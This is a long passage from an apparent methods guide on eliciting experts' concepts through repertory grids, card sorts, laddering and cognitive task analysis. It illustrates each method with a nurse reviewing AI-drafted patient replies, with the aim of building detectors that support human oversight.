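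Principal components analysis draws a map instead. It treats each construct as an axis and each reply as a point, then finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, followed by the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first. In the nurse's grid, the first direction accounts for 64% of the variation and separates the three replies she held from the three she sent. The second accounts for 32% and sets R3 apart, mainly because of its false reassurance. The map is handy, but the first two of four directions always account for at least half of the variation, even when the ratings are random. Gaines and Shaw write in *Computer Aided Constructivism* that people may also find the map hard to understand because it doesn't show the ratings behind it.

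Either analysis is best used to choose the next question. When Arthur's second construct, "flexible" versus "rigid", matched "involvement" at 75, PEGASUS prompted him for a way of learning that was involving but rigid. He gave "programmed text", a book that leads the reader through fixed steps. Including it lowers the match to 57 by the formula above. The investigator could likewise ask the nurse for a patient who keeps writing but whose messages never make her want to ring. She might think of a man who sends a photograph of his wound every week because the clinic told him to.

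The investigator could also show her R7 and R9 and ask how they differ. She may say that R9 leaves out when to seek help. If she can't see a difference that matters, the clinic's vocabulary might include a concept she lacks.

### Grids in expert systems

In the 1980s, many companies wanted expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's judgment as explicit rules, but getting the rules out of the specialist was slow. Gaines and Shaw suggested in 1980 that grids could help, and John Boose, at Boeing, independently built the Expertise Transfer System (ETS), which interviewed experts on a computer and turned their grids into rules. He reported success in a wide range of industrial projects. His later system, AQUINAS, arranged cases and constructs in hierarchies, because an ordinary grid can't record that one construct is a special case of another.

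Shaw and Gaines show the conversion with a geographer's grid of eleven techniques for making maps from scattered measurements. Their program, Induct, looked for constructs that predicted whether a technique needed a mathematical model. One of its rules was that a technique using many points needs no model. The rule was right every time, but only two of the eleven techniques were rated as using many points. Three of the eleven needed no model, so the program calculated the probability of being right both times by chance as 3/11 × 3/11, or 7.44%. Since the program tried many rules, this one may fit by luck. The rule is worth checking with the geographer before anyone builds it into software.

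WebGrid, Gaines and Shaw's later tool, runs in a web browser. A user can click on a construct to leave it out and see at once how the clusters change. In one of Gaines and Shaw's examples, removing a construct about equipment moves films and lectures closer together. If removing one uncertain row can change the clusters in the nurse's replies like this, the investigator shouldn't draw strong conclusions from those clusters.

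A variant of PEGASUS could compare a user's constructs with an expert's by their ratings rather than their wording. One user sorted some animals into "horrible creepy crawlies" and "nice, soft cuddly ones", and the program reported close matches with a biologist's "arachnida" and "warm-blooded mammals". An investigator could use the same method to connect the nurse's constructs to the clinic's labels. The nurse and a clinic manager would rate the same replies, each in their own terms, and the program would look for matching rows of ratings. A match shows only that the two distinctions agree on those replies. The user who sorted the animals may find beetles just as horrible as spiders, but the ratings would reveal this only if the set included a beetle.

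Expert systems were meant to decide in the expert's place, which is not the aim of concept-based oversight. The George Kelly Society mentions a closer parallel, in which investigators have used grids to refine the distinctions assembly-line workers make when looking for flaws in products.

### Specialists' ideas of human control

Defense researchers in the Netherlands and Australia used repertory grids to find out what specialists mean by "meaningful human control", the principle that people should keep control of moral decisions, including the use of force, when military systems use AI. In 2024 they interviewed twelve specialists for about two hours each: four in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one from the military. The interviews covered eight combinations of people and machines, ranging from an ordinary car and a remotely piloted Reaper drone to a small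 drone that hunts for one person's face and an AI agent that spreads propaganda online.

The specialists practiced on a cat, a fish, a dog and an elephant. They then compared the eight systems three at a time "from a perspective of control", and rated all eight from 1 to 5 on every construct. The researchers also supplied one construct to everyone, "morally permissible" versus "morally wrong".

The interviews produced 156 constructs. The researchers grouped 111 of them by hand into 17 shared constructs. The most common were autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and physical embodiment. Another 26 were unique to one person, and the rest were unclear. None of the shared constructs came up in all twelve interviews. On average, two specialists had in common only about 18% of the constructs that either of them gave. The specialists also used some terms in conflicting ways. Their ratings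 of the eight systems disagreed most on constructs about trust, team membership, moral sensitivity and training.

The disagreement over ratings is good evidence that people can use the same word for different concepts, though some of it may have other causes. Several specialists said they needed more context to judge what was morally permissible, such as how a system had been tested and when it would be used. The 18% overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody names all of their constructs in one session. If two people had the same constructs and each named a random 30% of them, their lists would also overlap by about 18%. The 18% figure also depends on how the researchers grouped the constructs, which they did largely by meaning. Karapanos and Martens warn against grouping different people's constructs by meaning without checking that the ratings agree.

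The supplied row is worth copying, using the nurse's own decisions as the ratings, with 1 for hold and 5 for send. In the small grid above, "ring" matches her decisions at 83, "repeat" at 67, and "urgency" (reversed) at 58. "Reassurance" matches at only 17, even when reversed, because R3 is the only one of the six replies that reassures far beyond the facts. A low match doesn't make a concept unimportant, though, since that excess reassurance was reason enough to hold R3.

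### Objections to the grid

Many constructs do not have two truly opposite poles. Yorke cites a study by Mair in which ten medical students supplied their own opposites for four adjectives, then separately chose the ten of twenty acquaintances who best fitted each pole. If the poles were true opposites, each acquaintance would be on exactly one list. Only 22% of the pairs of lists came within two people of this, and most overlapped substantially. Karapanos and Martens had fourteen people rate three product concepts on both poles of four ordinary pairs, such as practical and impractical. For all four pairs, a statistical model with two dimensions fitted the ratings better than a model with one. This suggests that even ordinary opposites are not exact opposites, though the study was very small.

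This matters less for oversight than it did to Kelly. A draft can stick to the facts in one paragraph and give reassurance the facts don't support in the next, and the detector only has to find the second paragraph. The investigator can use the contrast to elicit the concept, then either ask the nurse to rate each pole separately or drop the pole she never uses when deciding.

Short labels are a more serious problem. Yorke argues that a few words can't convey what people mean, and that grids leave out the examples and metaphors in which people often express personal meanings. He also thinks that a construct can change its meaning from one case to the next, which he regards as a fundamental flaw in the method. For example, the nurse's "can't wait" means in R3 that the patient may be seriously ill, but in R5 that the patient may be about to swallow the ibuprofen. The ratings of 5 and 4 look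 like different amounts of the same thing, and a detector built from the label might catch only illness.

The investigator can't detect this kind of confusion from the numbers. Gaines and Shaw discuss two people who rated video tape very differently as a way of learning, including on "flexible" versus "rigid". They may have disagreed about the word "flexible", or one may have pictured a prepared lesson and the other students filming their own work, and only they could say which. Karapanos and Martens found that by the rating stage, people often could not recall what had led them to a construct, and they recommend letting people reword their constructs and remove duplicates before rating. The investigator should also write down the nurse's explanation of each pole and the reply that prompted it. Another researcher had collected such explanations from science teachers, and Yorke found them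 far richer than the constructs themselves, though too individual to fit into a grid.

An investigator can also easily mistake similar ratings for the same meaning. "Ring" and "repeat" match at 67, and most of the difference between them comes from R3, whose patient has written about a new problem but clearly needs a call. Without R3 the score would be 90, and the investigator might merge the two constructs and build a detector that counts messages. It would work on R5 and R6 but miss every first message that ought to worry the overseer. Looking for a reply that separates the two constructs before merging them guards against this.

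Finally, a grid contains very few ratings for the amount of analysis software can do with it. Suppose someone rated six replies on twelve constructs completely at random. The average match would be about 20, not 0. Each of the 66 pairs of constructs would have about a 7% chance of matching at 67 or more in one direction or the other, so four or five pairs would look at least as closely related as "ring" and "repeat". Rating all ten replies helps, but matches like these also need checking on the drafts the investigator set aside.

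## Card sorts and laddering

A grid puts every distinction on a scale between two poles, but some don't fit on such a scale. When the nurse finishes reading a draft, she might send it, have it rewritten or ring the patient, and none of these lies between the other two. A card sort lets her make as many piles as she needs. Laddering starts from a concept she has already named and has her explain why it matters or how she can tell that it applies. Both methods grew out of Kelly's work. Researchers had paid little formal attention to sorting before Rugg and McGeorge (1997) wrote *The sorting techniques*, a tutorial that users still follow.

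### Open, closed and repeated sorts

In an open sort, the nurse groups the drafts however she likes, then names each pile and the criterion she used. In a closed sort, the investigator supplies the piles and the nurse decides only which draft goes where. In a repeated sort, she sorts the same drafts several times, each time by a new criterion, until she can't think of another. Fincher and Tenenberg (2005) write in *Making sense of card sorting data* that people find sorting easy because it puts no pressure on their time or memory.

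An open sort yields a criterion, its categories and the category of each draft. A closed sort yields only the category of each draft, so it suits other tasks, such as checking whether the clinic's labels fit the nurse's work. If those labels are "incomplete", "contradicts the chart" and "fine", she has nowhere to put the two drafts she held because she wanted to ring the patient. The investigator should add a pile for "none of these" and count the drafts she puts there.

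*Using Repeated Single-Criterion Card Sorting to Elicit User Perceptions and Constructs* (De Quincey, 2025) gives a step-by-step protocol based on Rugg and McGeorge's tutorial. It calls for 8 to 20 numbered cards, so the nurse's ten replies are enough. The investigator first demonstrates a sort on an unrelated subject, such as cars, to avoid suggesting categories. The nurse then picks one criterion and sorts the cards into piles, which can include "don't know" and "not applicable". If she tries to sort by two criteria at once, such as "urgent and badly worded", the investigator asks her to sort once by urgency and once by wording. After each sort, the investigator records the criterion and each pile's name and card numbers. When she runs out of criteria, the investigator picks two cards at random and asks for a difference between them that she could use for another sort.

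Later criteria can be the most personal. De Quincey and Mitchell (2022), in *Card Sorting for User Experience Design*, asked 52 people to sort 12 popular songs repeatedly. Many people sorted by genre, gender and speed, and they largely agreed on these. The remaining criteria were individual, such as "songs that make me cry". A vocabulary built from the criteria most people share would leave that one out, and probably "I'd want to ring this one" too.

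### Counting and comparing piles

Suppose the nurse first sorts the ten replies by topic, and then by what she would do next.

| Criterion | First pile | Second pile | Third pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question is about | Medicines: R4, R5, R6, R7, R10 | Symptoms: R3, R8, R9 | Other: R1, R2 |
| What I'd do next | Ring the patient: R3, R5, R6 | Have it rewritten: R4, R10 | Send it: R1, R2, R7, R8, R9 |

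The simplest analysis is a co-occurrence count. For each pair of replies, the investigator counts how many times the nurse put them in the same pile. Ten replies make 45 pairs. Four pairs share a pile in both sorts, 20 in only one, and 21 in neither. R6 and R7, both about missed doses, score 1 because they have the same topic but she would ring only one of the patients.

R8 and R9 score 2. When she runs out of criteria, pairs that always end up together are good ones to ask about, as R7 and R9 were in the grid. They are probably better than two cards picked at random.

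The edit distance compares whole sorts. It is the smallest number of cards that someone would have to move to turn one sort into the other, ignoring the names of the piles. To find it by hand, pair each pile in one sort with a different pile in the other so that the paired piles share as many cards as possible. Those cards stay where they are and the rest move. With n cards,

distance = n − (largest possible number of shared cards).

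Here the best pairing matches "medicines" with "have it rewritten" (sharing R4 and R10), "symptoms" with "ring the patient" (R3), and "other" with "send it" (R1 and R2). Five cards stay in place, so the distance is 10 − 5 = 5. Petrie, Power and colleagues (2011), in *Using card sorts for understanding website information architectures*, express the distance as a percentage of the cards, which is 50% in this example, to compare sets of different sizes.

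A distance of 5 is large for these piles. Dealing the ten cards at random into piles of the same sizes would give an average distance of about 4.5, and the largest possible distance is 6. The nurse's two criteria are therefore no closer than two random sorts would be on average.

Suppose she sorts a third time, by how worried she is about the patient. She is very worried about R3, R4, R5 and R6, slightly worried about R10, and not worried about the others. Moving only R4 turns her second sort into this one, so the distance between them is 1. Dealing the cards at random would produce a distance this small only about once in 600 tries, so the two sorts may use the same criterion under different names.

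The investigator can find out whether the nurse has one concept or two by asking her about the card that moved. She may say that R4's advice to take amoxicillin alarmed her but a corrected reply would deal with it, whereas no reply could deal with R5. If so, she has two concepts that coincide on nine of these ten drafts, and a detector for one would sometimes be wrong about the other. If she says she misplaced the card, the investigator can treat the two concepts as one.

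Edit distance also helps the investigator avoid being misled by the names of piles. Fincher and Tenenberg describe a large study in which programming students sorted terms from their courses. Several students gave piles names such as "difficult" or "hard", but when Deibel and colleagues compared those sorts by edit distance, they found little similarity in the cards in those piles. The investigator could compare the nurse's piles with the clinic manager's in the same way.

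Counting criteria is a poor measure of how many concepts someone has, because a person can keep producing slight variations of one sort. As Fincher and Tenenberg explain, Fossum and Haller instead measure the smallest total edit distance needed to link all of a person's sorts. The nurse's first two sorts are 5 apart. Her third is 1 from the second, so it raises her total only to 6. A high total doesn't prove knowledge, though, because Fossum and Haller found that randomly generated sorts score very high.

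### Cards or a screen

The investigator could print the replies or show them on a computer. Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, compared sorting objects, cards and on-screen labels in the same domain. They found no significant differences in the types of knowledge elicited, and concluded that computer versions would elicit the same knowledge as manual ones. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the experiment could have missed a real difference.

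To measure the difference, Petrie and colleagues had 218 students sort topics from museum and news websites, using printed cards for one set and a web page for the other. Among native English speakers, the average groupings from cards and screen differed by 7.5% of the museum topics and 6.0% of the news topics. Both differed by 22.5% to 36% from how real websites arrange the same topics. Sorting on screen took longer. The groupings are averages over 30 or more people, so they don't show how much one person's piles would change, but there is no sign that the medium matters much.

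Printed cards are easy to spread out and compare, but a full draft and a chart won't fit on the front of one. *Card Sorting*, a review of current practice, mentions that early psychologists often put a description of each item on the back of its card. The nurse's cards could have a one-line summary on the front and the full draft on the back, with the chart open beside her.

### Surface features and leftover piles

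The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for designers, warns that people may sort items by surface characteristics without considering how they would use them. The nurse's sort by topic is an example. Topic may not predict her decisions. She held four of the five replies about medicines and only one of the other five, but if she had held five of the ten at random, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least four were about medicines. Topic also doesn't explain why she held R6 but sent R7, since both have the same topic.

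Even an experienced nurse may sort cards by superficial features, and the choice of cards again affects the result. In a famous 1981 study, Chi and colleagues asked eight physics students and eight advanced doctoral students to group problems by how they would solve them. The beginners grouped them by visible features, such as ramps and pendulums, and the advanced students by principles, such as conservation of energy. However, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, report that attempts to repeat the result usually fail. Veldhuis, for instance, tried with 94 beginners and 20 professors. He could draw no conclusion from ordinary textbook problems, and found the expected pattern among the experts only when he used sets in which every problem had exactly one principle and one visible feature.

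Wolf and colleagues then gave 50 problems to 18 professors and 23 students. The number of piles and the size of the largest pile did not reliably distinguish professors from students. Most of the variation was between people they call "stackers", who make a few large piles, and "spreaders", who make many small ones. The number of piles the nurse makes may therefore reflect how she likes to sort rather than how finely she judges. If she puts seven of the ten replies in one pile, the investigator can ask her to split it before concluding that she sees those replies as alike.

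Reminding the nurse of the purpose may help only a little. Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017) found that 80 of 81 people sorted everyday objects mostly by theme, grouping things related in use, rather than by kind. People still made many thematic groups when explicitly told to sort by kind. Letting the nurse sort by topic first and then asking for another criterion is probably easier than trying to prevent the topic sort.

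Leftover piles cause a less obvious problem. "Other" holds R1, about stitches, and R2, about a blood test. The nurse put them together because neither fitted elsewhere, but the co-occurrence count treats them as alike. If the investigator gives each its own pile, their count drops from 2 to 1. The distance between the first two sorts rises from 5 to 6, because the leftover pile had made the two criteria look slightly more similar than they are. The investigator should ask the nurse what the cards in such a pile have in common and, if the answer is nothing, count each as a pile of one. Cards the nurse left there because she couldn't judge them belong under "don't know".

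### Laddering up and down

A detector still can't use a pile named "ring the patient", because the name gives an action but not the signs that call for it. Laddering can supply those signs. Dennis Hinkle devised it for a 1965 dissertation, on the theory that the meaning of a construct lies in what it implies and what implies it. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, the interviewer asks which pole of a construct the person prefers and why, then asks the same about the answer, and usually ends at a statement of the person's values. *Laddering & Pyramiding-Correction* (Walker, 1996) gives a classroom example that went from curly versus straight hair to interesting versus boring.

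The interviewer can also go down, by asking "how would I know?" or "in what way?" Landfield, who described this in detail in 1971, called it pyramiding. For oversight it is the more useful direction. Starting from "I'd want to ring this one", the investigator might ask the nurse "why does that matter?" twice and "how can you tell?" twice, and get this ladder:

| Step | Concept |
|---|---|
| Two up | We could answer every question and still miss what's wrong |
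| One up | The patient may be worried about something they haven't mentioned |
| Start | I'd want to ring this one |
| One down | The patient keeps coming back |
| Two down | Three or more messages in a week, each about something slightly different |

Software can check most of the bottom step, which fits R5 and R6 and excludes the man with the weekly wound photograph. The upper steps can cover cases the bottom step misses. For example, the step above the start applies to a patient who writes only once but mentions in passing that her sister died of the same illness.

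The ladder has a gap because its lower steps give no reason to ring the patient in R3. Korenini (2012), in *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD*, warns that upward laddering often misses lower concepts like this. He compares the result to describing safe driving as only checking the mirror. To find such gaps, his program has the person rate every case on every concept, then compares the ratings on a higher concept with what the lower ones predict. R3 would stand out in the nurse's grid, which should prompt the investigator to ask "how else can you tell?" The nurse might then add "a new symptom that could be serious".

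Korenini demonstrates this with a teacher of Slovene who compared four textbooks. She supplied four constructs, and laddering up from each led to the same one: the book was an efficient way to learn the language. When he asked why efficiency mattered, she thought the answer was self-evident. An ordinary laddering interview would have ended there, with five constructs. Korenini then asked what she meant by efficient, and she split it into learning new words, phrases, complex sentences and grammar. After more questions up and down the ladder, she had produced 17 constructs. This is a single interview by the inventor of the method, but the lesson is easy to apply. If the nurse says she wants "a better reply", the investigator should ask "better in what way?" before asking why.

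Each step up the ladder may not reach a more general concept. Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016), in *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data*, reanalyzed the 28 grids in Hinkle's dissertation and found about as many implications from the laddered concepts to the starting concepts as in the other direction, so the laddered concepts were not necessarily higher in any hierarchy. The investigator can use a ladder as a list of related concepts without assuming that its order matches how the nurse organizes them.

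### How much laddering produces

*Laddering* (Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, 1994) reports three experiments. In the first, on metallic corrosion, neither repeated laddering nor feedback in the form of rules written in simplified English changed how much people produced. The second compared laddering with three other techniques in medical diagnosis, and laddering was the most productive, as it had been in earlier studies of other subjects. In the third, people tried laddering with text, with diagrams and with a computer tool. The amount they produced varied between versions, but they did not prefer one to another.

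The second result is the most encouraging for a clinic, though productivity isn't quite what an investigator needs. The nurse could probably list thirty signs of a worried patient from her training but use only two of them when she decides. A large yield would be a drawback if most of it came from textbooks. How laddering compares with interviews and with thinking aloud is a separate question.

### Invented reasons

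Someone who is asked "why?" usually gives an answer, whether or not she knows. Suppose the nurse explains that she held R6 because missed doses can be dangerous. That reason is plausible, but it applies equally to R7, which she sent. The investigator can test each reason by looking for another draft that it applies to but that she treated differently. Finding one doesn't prove that she made the reason up. Suppose she says she held R10 because it left out when to seek help, but she sent R9, which left out the same thing. She may have invented the reason for R10 or overlooked the omission in R9. Showing her a few more drafts with similar omissions would help the investigator tell which.

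Exact numbers are especially suspect. The nurse has probably never counted messages, and may have said "three or more" only because the investigator wanted something observable. Before anyone builds that threshold into a detector, she should see drafts to patients who have written twice and to patients who have written five times about the same thing. The investigator could also change one detail of a real case, asking whether she would still have held R6 if the patient had been writing for the first time.

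People are more likely to invent answers when pressed for too many steps. Korenini notes that they drift to another subject when the connections between their ideas are weak, and that pauses and unfinished sentences are warning signs. He advises going back to the last answer that was on the subject. There is also an ethical reason to stop early, since upward questions can soon reach beliefs that a person would rather not discuss at work. *Advanced* describes a laddering program that stops after two levels because software can't notice when someone is uncomfortable. Two steps up are probably enough for the nurse. Going down, the investigator can continue until the nurse names something visible in the draft, the chart or the earlier messages. If she can't, it is better to record "can't say how she knows" than to accept a guess, and to return to that concept later by going through a real case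 with her in detail.

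## Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues and judgments behind skilled work. A concept that the nurse can't explain may become clearer if she goes back through one case in which she used it. Grids, card sorts and ladders treat each reply as a finished item, but when she judged the ibuprofen reply, she read the question and the draft, went back to the earlier messages, and changed her mind along the way. Cognitive task analysis can reveal what comparing replies may miss, such as what she noticed first, what she expected to happen next, and what would have changed her decision.

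Some of this knowledge isn't written down anywhere. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see on buildings downtown. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected no planes to take off until after lunch. Hoffman doubts that an official procedure would ever include such a rule. Comparing past forecasts probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because she got the cue by looking out the window.

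### The critical decision method

Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published the best-known of these methods, the critical decision method, in 1989. It grew out of interviews with officers who command crews at fires. They adapted an older interview, the critical incident technique, in which people describe a notable event and what they did. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, explain that the older technique describes what people did, whereas cognitive task analysis uses the event to study how they were thinking.

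The fire officers seldom compared options. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) reports that the officers recognized a situation as typical, and so knew what they could achieve, what to watch for and what to do. If they had time, they imagined carrying out the usual response and looked for problems. One commander, rescuing an unconscious woman from an overpass, rejected two standard pieces of equipment this way before settling on a ladder belt. The nurse may also recognize a kind of patient rather than add up points for and against sending, in which case the interviewer should ask what she recognized.

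The interview takes up to two hours and goes over the same event several times.

1. **Choose a hard incident.** Klein and MacGregor look for events that someone with less experience might have handled badly, and for errors. The person tells the whole story with few interruptions.
2. **Build a timeline.** The interviewer writes down what happened and what the person knew at each point, then goes over it with them for corrections.
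3. **Probe each decision point.** This is any moment when the person could have acted differently, even if they considered only one action. The interviewer asks about cues, goals and alternatives.
4. **Ask "what if".** The interviewer changes one detail and asks what the person would have done.

Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the last three months, although they found that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year or more. Those were vivid events, sometimes with lives at stake, and people had talked about them since. The nurse has no reason to remember a draft about ibuprofen for that long. The investigator should pick a recent draft and reopen it, along with the chart and the earlier messages. If the clinic's software logs which pages she opened and when, the investigator can also use the logs to correct her timeline. Investigators could rarely check fire officers'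 accounts this way.

While building the timeline, the interviewer marks each point where the person's understanding changed. Klein and MacGregor distinguish new information that adds detail to the person's existing understanding from information that makes the person replace one goal with another. The second kind deserves more time, because a concept that changes what the nurse is trying to do probably also affects whether she sends the draft.

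### Questions that bring out concepts

Interviewers choose questions to suit each project. Klein and MacGregor based their choices on the sponsor's needs and the time available. The questions below are theirs, adapted for the nurse.

| Probe | Question | What the answer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | What had you just read when you started to worry? | Evidence that a detector could look for |
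| Missing information | What did you want to know that wasn't there? | An absence that matters to her |
| Expectation | What did you think would happen if you sent it? | The harm she is trying to prevent |
| Goal | What were you trying to do at that point, and did it change? | The place where a new concept took over |
| Alternative | What else could you have done, and why didn't you? | The boundary between two concepts |
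| Earlier case | Which patient did this remind you of, and what was different? | More examples, including near misses |
| Novice | Where would a new nurse go wrong here? | Cues she learned from experience |
| What if | What one change would have made you send it? | The limit of the concept |

The novice and "what if" questions are especially useful for building a vocabulary because they ask for a difference. The list leaves out "Why did you hold it?" because she might invent a reason, as she might in laddering.

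### One held reply

Suppose the investigator uses R5, the ibuprofen reply, which the nurse held without being sure why. At first she remembers only that she "didn't like it". Going through the timeline produces this table.

| Moment | What she noticed | What she made of it | Candidate concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the question | The patient wants to take ibuprofen with a new tablet | Routine, but the patient may take it today | Can't wait |
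| Reads the draft | It correctly says to avoid ibuprofen | Nothing to fix, so she is about to send it | None |
| Recognizes the name and opens the earlier messages | Three other questions that week, about food, driving and splitting the tablet | Someone who only wanted facts would have stopped by now | Keeps coming back with a new question |
| Rereads the question | It doesn't say what the ibuprofen is for, and the chart mentions no pain | There may be a symptom that nobody has asked about | Wants a remedy but doesn't say what for |
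| Rereads the draft | It answers the question and asks nothing | The patient may go away without mentioning the symptom | Ends the conversation too soon |

In the third row, her goal changed from checking an answer to finding out what was wrong. The last two concepts had not come up in the grid, the card sorts or the ladder, perhaps because each depends on something missing from the text, and people comparing two replies tend to compare what the replies contain.

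The investigator then changes one detail at a time. The nurse says she would have sent the draft if the patient had said the ibuprofen was for a sprained ankle. If this had been the patient's only message all year, she would have had the draft rewritten to ask what the ibuprofen was for. If all four messages had asked the same question, she would have wanted a clearer answer rather than a phone call. Her answers show limits on "keeps coming back" that can't be found by counting messages.

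Only the last concept in the table is a property of the draft alone. The others depend on the patient's messages or the chart, so a detector that reads only the draft could not detect them. It is better to learn this before anyone builds the detectors.

The story is also worth keeping. Klein and MacGregor found that many administrators preferred brief accounts of real cases to tables of decision types. One sponsor who wanted an expert system dropped the project after reading such accounts of how data analysts worked.

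### Cues that the textbooks left out

Nurses in neonatal intensive care sometimes suspect that a premature infant is ill before tests confirm it. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported on critical decision interviews with 17 experienced neonatal nurses. Of the 70 cues the nurses had used to recognize illness, 25 did not appear in the medical or training literature. The nurses had mentioned few of these clearly when simply asked to describe what happened, so the interviewers' probing questions produced much of the new information.

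*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) gives a fuller account of a similar study, on a dangerous bowel infection. The 19 nurses came from three hospitals. Fourteen had at least five years' experience in neonatal intensive care, and managers had named them as experts. The other five had one to three years' experience. The interviewers asked each nurse to describe a time she correctly suspected the infection, then a time she wrongly suspected it and a time she missed it. They divided the incidents into 117 stages, starting a new one whenever the nurse's assessment changed.

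Most of the signs were already in the textbooks, but the books listed early and late signs together. The nurses' accounts put them in order. A swelling belly came up in 29% of stages at the lowest level of concern and 45% at the next level. One or two early bowel signs made a nurse watch for others. Two or more, along with signs of infection such as a change in color, usually led her to tell a doctor or the nurse in charge. Any late sign, such as a hard belly, called for immediate help. The nurses also judged each sign against what was normal for that baby and searched the chart for a harmless explanation.

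In oversight, a familiar label such as "swelling" can therefore still leave out an important concept that the overseer uses. A detector for swelling would not reproduce the judgment that swelling, a second early bowel sign, and a color change together require a doctor.

*The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes a later project on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Interviews with 14 physicians yielded 23 incidents. One important cue was capillary refill, the time skin takes to regain its color after being pressed. Physicians assessed it in several ways, which the name alone would not have revealed, so the team made a separate list of what the physicians looked and felt for.

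These studies show that interviews can reveal knowledge that documents lack. They are weaker evidence that the cues are correct or that only experts know them. In the bowel study, Militello found few differences between the two groups of nurses, perhaps because even the less experienced group had at least two years in nursing. The sepsis team built its cues into simulated cases, and physicians recognized sepsis in 19 of 54 simulations. The estimated odds of recognizing it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, which is compatible with no advantage.

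### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

A critical decision interview needs a skilled interviewer. Beginners struggle to find a good incident and often start probing before they have established the timeline. In 1998, Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, a simpler set of methods, after the US Navy asked for something its instructors could use. Militello describes three interviews, which an investigator can use separately or together.

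- **Task diagram.** The nurse breaks the job into three to six steps and marks those that need difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less. She might mark "check the earlier messages" and "decide whether a written answer is enough", but not "check the dose".
- **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer asks for short examples of particular skills, such as noticing something others missed or improvising. Each example leads to questions about the cues she used and what makes the situation hard for a beginner.
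- **Simulation interview.** The nurse works through a prepared case, then identifies the main judgments she made. For each one, the interviewer asks what she thought was going on, which cues mattered and what mistakes a beginner might make.

In Hoffman's version of the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks about a time when the person's own judgment conflicted with the data or equipment. This question suits AI oversight particularly well. The nurse would describe a draft that looked fine but that she didn't trust. In a simulation interview, the investigator can also give several overseers the same case, which is impossible when each chooses an incident from memory.

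To test the methods, Militello recruited graduate students who had never done cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. The students obtained accurate, job-relevant information and turned it into training materials, so a clinic without a specialist could reasonably try these methods. However, accurate and relevant material can still leave out important concepts, and a short example is less likely than a full incident to show how an assessment changed.

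### Thinking aloud

An investigator can avoid relying on the nurse's memory by having her talk while she works. In a think-aloud session, she reviews new drafts and says whatever passes through her mind. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who wrote the standard account of the method, advise against asking for explanations. If she falls silent, the investigator says only "keep talking". Afterwards someone transcribes the recording, divides the transcript into short statements and codes each one, for example as a cue, an expectation or a decision.

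Thinking aloud suits reviewing drafts better than fighting fires, since the nurse works at a desk and mostly with text. She might say "ibuprofen, no, that's right... oh, him again... what's he taking it for?" This shows the order of her thoughts without her having to reconstruct it. But "him again" doesn't explain what she recognized, and she may not see a draft like R5 in an hour. The investigator can use the recording to choose moments to ask about afterwards, keeping her spontaneous remarks separate from her answers to questions.

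The instruction not to explain matters because explaining can change how people think. A 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on task performance, but people asked to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. If the nurse has to justify each decision as she makes it, she may review more carefully than she does on a busy shift with forty drafts, and the investigator would then get an inaccurate picture of how she usually reviews.

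### Reliability and validity

In 1998, Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt reviewed the quality of critical decision data. According to Militello's summary, they cited research in which people described incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview. This is encouraging evidence of reliability, but a person can get a story wrong the first time and then repeat it faithfully, especially if they have told it often. Consistent accounts of one incident also don't show that a different incident would yield the same concepts.

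Another source of error is the analyst who turns the story into a list of cues. In the bowel study, two people separately coded 24 of the 117 stages. Militello measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Militello reports 0.81 for cues, 0.82 for the nurse's level of concern, 0.74 for whether she suspected the infection, and 0.50 for her actions. The coders could identify cues fairly consistently. Kappa doesn't measure whether the nurses had used those cues, since both coders were reading the same account.

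Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt relied mainly on the neonatal research for evidence of validity. A separate group of nurses judged the findings, which included expertise missing from training materials, to be accurate, useful and specific. Those judgments make it unlikely that the interviewees had invented the cues, but nurses who share a mistaken belief about a cue would also find it accurate. Klein and MacGregor add that people nearly always liked the reports about them, but this is even weaker evidence of validity.

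### The limits of self-report

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their judgments, and give plausible reasons instead. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behavior often matched what outsiders guessed from a description of the situation. If a colleague who has never seen R5 would guess the same reasons the nurse gives, the nurse may be reporting what nurses generally believe.

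Experts also leave out a lot of what they do know. Sullivan, Clark and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the neck, and reported in 2014 that the surgeons omitted an average of 73% of the decision steps, a rough figure because there were only five. In later interviews, the surgeons described 44% of all the steps in the procedure unprompted and 66% with prompting. The true omissions could be larger, because the researchers built the full list of steps from interviews with surgeons, so it can't include a step that none of them could report.

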